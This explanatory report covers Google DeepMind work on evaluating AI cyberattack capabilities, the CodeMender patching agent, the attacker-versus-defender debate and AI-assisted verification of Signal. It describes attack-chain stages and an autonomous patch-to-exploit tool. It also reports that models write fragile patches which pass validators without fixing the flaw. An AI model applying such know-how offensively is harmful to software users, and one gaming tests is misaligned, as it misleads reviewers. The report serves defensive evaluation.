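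No statement on agent security by Popa alone has surfaced. A warning reported by Montti (2026) in *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* could be mistaken for one. In it, a "Senior Staff Research Scientist" at the company says that any system at scale will naturally fail. Popa had that title in 2025, but many of her colleagues may have it too, and nothing identifies her as the speaker. The remark may come from a Google DeepMind podcast episode on AI agents, which moon.fm (2026) lists for the day before Montti's article without naming the guest.

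## Preventing cyber misuse by testing models and repairing code

To keep a model's hacking skills away from attackers, a developer first has to know which of those skills would help them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find out. Popa shares the paper's arguments with seven co-authors, and those of the accompanying blog post, *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), with two.

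### Where AI lowers an attacker's costs

Most earlier tests scored models on hacking puzzles. Rodriguez and colleagues object that a security team can't tell from such a score what to strengthen. They think the main danger is that AI could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap, because cost has so far limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software, for example, can take an expert months.

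The framework covers the attack chain, the stages of a cyberattack from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. To learn which stages require the most resources, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks without AI. These included the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of the cost |
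|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target's staff and systems | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious program or other tools | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target, for instance by email | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 10% |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access | 3% |
| Command and control | Sets up hidden communication with the hacked machines | 6% |
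| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys something | 18% |

The paper defines a bottleneck as a stage that accounts for at least 10% of an attack's total cost. The figure for the last stage depends heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and drops to 11% without it.

The team also studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Many were modest, such as looking up published flaws or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. From this and other records of past attacks the authors chose seven types to track:

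- phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

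Finally, they picked 50 challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from a private collection owned by the company Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

The evidence has some gaps. Part of it comes from known hacking groups' use of Gemini, so it would miss attackers who run open models on their own machines. The cost estimates rely on the judgement of a few people at one company, though a second expert checked each case.

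### How a costly stage becomes cheap

Suppose an attack costs $500,000, divided as in the table. Preparing the tools takes 36% of that, or $180,000. If an AI model does nine-tenths of this work at almost no cost, the stage costs $18,000 and the whole attack $338,000. A criminal group expecting a $400,000 ransom would have lost money before but would now make a profit.

The same 90% saving on installation would cut the total by less than 3%. Other things being equal, a model that is very good at installation is therefore less worrying than one that is fairly good at preparing tools.

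The saving also changes what defenders should prioritise. Preparing tools now accounts for about 5% of the cost, while reconnaissance, at $95,000, has risen from 19% to 28%. A company can't easily make malicious tools expensive again, but it can make reconnaissance harder by taking forgotten servers offline and publishing less about the software it uses. Flynn and colleagues present helping defenders set such priorities as the framework's main purpose.

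The averages come from large individual attacks, and the calculation looks different for mass crime. A group that uses one tool against a hundred victims spreads the tool's cost over all of them, so AI that speeds up the work on each victim may matter more.

### What the tests found in 2025

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on tasks that involved avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and about 6% on exploiting flaws. It often made small errors in its commands or got stuck trying minor variations of an approach that had already failed.

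Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at greater scale. They also found that existing tests did not adequately cover evasion (hiding an intrusion) and persistence (keeping access to a hacked system), where they thought AI had significant potential.

The conclusion about breakthroughs is out of date. It applies to a model from early 2025 that could run only 30 commands per challenge, and that model might have done better with more time.

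### How 2026 compares

By October 2026 Google had a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Google DeepMind reported that it scored 88.2% on a test of finding flaws, 54.8% on exploiting them and 71.0% on repairing them (O'Shei, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*). The 2025 tests were different, so comparing the scores directly would be misleading, but the choice of test probably doesn't explain most of the change.

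Better evidence came on 1 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI. Nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". Today it would be much harder to defend a finding that leading models are unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

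Real attacks have changed less than models' test results. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents that work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agents had no tools that a typical attacker would lack. The agency said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues similarly described AI as adding speed and scale to familiar attacks.

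*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a program that Google's Threat Intelligence Group found on an attacker's exposed server. A patch is an update that repairs a flaw, and comparing the code before and after it can show where the flaw was. The program makes this comparison for popular web software, then writes and launches an attack with no person involved. Two months earlier, the group had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

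Attackers have now automated the exploitation of flaws, which was the weakest skill in the 2025 tests. Avoiding detection, the strongest skill, has yet to show up in their attacks. The NCSC and Google both say that current attack agents leave a lot of traces and are fairly easy to spot. The people who built these agents may just not have tried to make them stealthy, and the NCSC warns that later ones might be. The framework's way of dividing up an attack has held up better than its scores, which a developer would need to update with each new model.

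### CodeMender

If attackers can exploit flaws faster, defenders have to repair them faster too. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, October 2025) presents an AI agent that does some of this repair work.

CodeMender first looks for the root cause of a flaw, which may not be where the program crashed. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. But the error was in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading a document. A patch that only blocked the bad write would have stopped that crash, but the tracking error could have caused another. CodeMender traced the error with a debugger and a code search tool, and the final patch changed only a few lines.

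The agent then checks that the patched program still compiles and passes its tests, and a language model compares the old and new code to find unintended changes. If a check fails, CodeMender tries again. The comparison is useful, but a language model may miss a mistake that another one made. When the post appeared, human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the software's maintainers.

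Popa and Flynn reported that in six months the team had "upstreamed" 72 security fixes, meaning the fixes were added to the official versions of open-source projects. Some of these projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code.

CodeMender can also make code safer before anyone finds a particular flaw. The team used it on parts of libwebp, a widely used image compression library. Attackers had previously used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. CodeMender added annotations that tell the compiler how much memory each part of the code may use, and the compiler then inserts checks. If a malicious image would cause a write past the limit, the program stops before the attacker can take control.

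Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made that flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated code, "unexploitable forever". The claim is strong, but the reasoning is sound because the check works even against undiscovered flaws. The protection covers only annotated code in copies of the library built with a compiler that supports the checks, and an attacker might still be able to crash the program.

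#### Status in 2026

CodeMender is now a commercial product as well as a research project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports that business customers can use it through Google's platform for AI agents. IT Brief New Zealand adds that customers can have it analyse code in an isolated environment they manage. According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, the customer's developers still review and approve the patches.

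In July 2026 Google also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that finds bugs in open-source software by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, CodeMender now tries to supply a patch with the report (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). The patching service is in beta, and projects can opt out.

The quality of the patches is still hard to judge. Popa and Flynn promised technical papers "in the coming months", but none has turned up so far. Google's announcements also omit the acceptance rate, and 72 fixes would be much more impressive out of 80 submissions than out of 700.

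Research on other AI systems gives reasons for caution. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading mid-2026 models to repair six serious, complicated flaws. Few patches met their standard for success, which was to close every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

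The researchers did not test CodeMender, and they deliberately chose hard cases. But some of their trials let the model revise its patch in response to an automatic validator, so validation alone doesn't solve the problem. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, similarly reports that some AI-written patches stop a program from crashing but leave the underlying flaw, and that benchmarks often miss this. That is a reason to be careful with figures such as Gemini 4 Carbon's 71.0%. It also suggests that human review is still important, and that Google should publish how often reviewers reject CodeMender's patches.

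### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Popa and Flynn make the case for CodeMender by arguing that as AI finds more flaws, people will struggle to keep up with the repairs on their own. This is a narrower claim than that AI favours defenders. No statement by Popa has been found on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

There is a reasonable case that defenders have the advantage, because a developer can search its own code before releasing it, and a single repair protects everyone who installs it. Developers are already using AI this way on a large scale. In early November 2026, the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

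Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, takes the opposite view, at least for the near future. Martin (2026) summarises his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the break-in either works or fails. A defender's agent often has no such signal. It also acts on systems that people are using, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action, which slows the defence.

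Chismon's argument is weaker for writing patches than for installing them. CodeMender can test a patch on a separate copy of the program, where a mistake harms nobody, and the tests give an imperfect signal of success. A hospital that installs the patch on its live systems still faces the problem he describes.

#### Slow patching

Slow installation of patches is probably the most serious weakness in the case for defenders, because publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look. Suppose 10,000 servers run a flawed program, and 10% of those still unpatched install the patch each day. About 420 servers will still be exposed if attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from the patch, but 9,000 will be exposed if AI lets them do it in one day.

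Riley describes an August 2026 case in which security researchers used language models to build working attacks on print management software within a day of the flaws becoming public. A campaign that probably also relied on language models began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. A better repair agent would have done little for those victims unless they had also installed the repairs sooner. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours. Doing so would help a great deal, but it is difficult for anyone who has to test updates first.

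#### The burden on maintainers

Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and someone has to read each proposed patch. If each review takes an hour, a thousand patches a month would take about six people working full-time. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that AI submissions overwhelm maintainers and that many AI-generated patches take more time than they save.

Google filters CodeMender's patches before maintainers see them. In its work for OSS-Fuzz, CodeMender starts from bugs that the service has already confirmed, which avoids most false alarms, and Google withholds patches from projects that don't accept AI-written code. Google's engineers also review the proposed patches, but only during the beta. After that, maintainers will have more work unless the automatic checks improve.

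#### Dual use

Exploiting a flaw is often the best way to confirm that it is real, so a model that is good at repairing software will usually be good at attacking it too. Google has responded by giving defenders access first. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that trusted defenders received that model without its cyber safeguards before the general release. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Gemini 4 Carbon also went to vetted defenders first. In July, Popa and Flynn had defended the same kind of restriction for a smaller model.

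A head start helps only if users install the repairs, and it may be short. The NCSC says attackers already combine their tools with capable open models or buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

Chismon seems to be right about the short term, based on the evidence up to December 2026. AI is helping attackers most against organisations that patch slowly or leave old weaknesses open, and there are many of them. Software maintained by a large team may already be getting safer. CodeMender could bring some of that benefit to smaller projects, but its published results are too limited to show that it has.

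### Proving that code is secure

Defenders might do better in the long run by ruling out whole types of attack in advance instead of racing to patch each flaw. Formal verification does this by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, but it used to be too laborious for most software. Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified core protections in the code of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The announcement does not credit Popa, although the subject is close to her field.

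Schneier (2026) describes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* how the researchers and several AI models first turned Signal's security goals, such as ensuring that only the intended recipient can read a message, into precise mathematical statements. Human experts reviewed every statement. AI agents then wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks each step. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review, and the project took four weeks.

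Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, which gives defenders the clear signal that Chismon says they usually lack. People don't have to read all 6.5 million lines of proof, but they do have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the security goals and describe how the processor behaves, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). If one of those 26,000 lines is wrong, even a valid proof may not protect anyone.

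The team found no new flaws in the code it examined. To check that the method could detect real flaws, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each bug broke a security guarantee.

The result is impressive but covers only part of Signal. According to EconoTimes, the researchers verified a small test program that uses Signal's code for two-person conversations. They left out key generation, and the proofs assume that the underlying cryptographic methods are secure. A proof about messages in transit also doesn't protect a user whose phone an attacker already controls.

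Signal was also a favourable case, because cryptographers have spent years working out exactly what its protocol should guarantee. Most software has no such specification, so someone would have to write one before an agent could prove anything about it.
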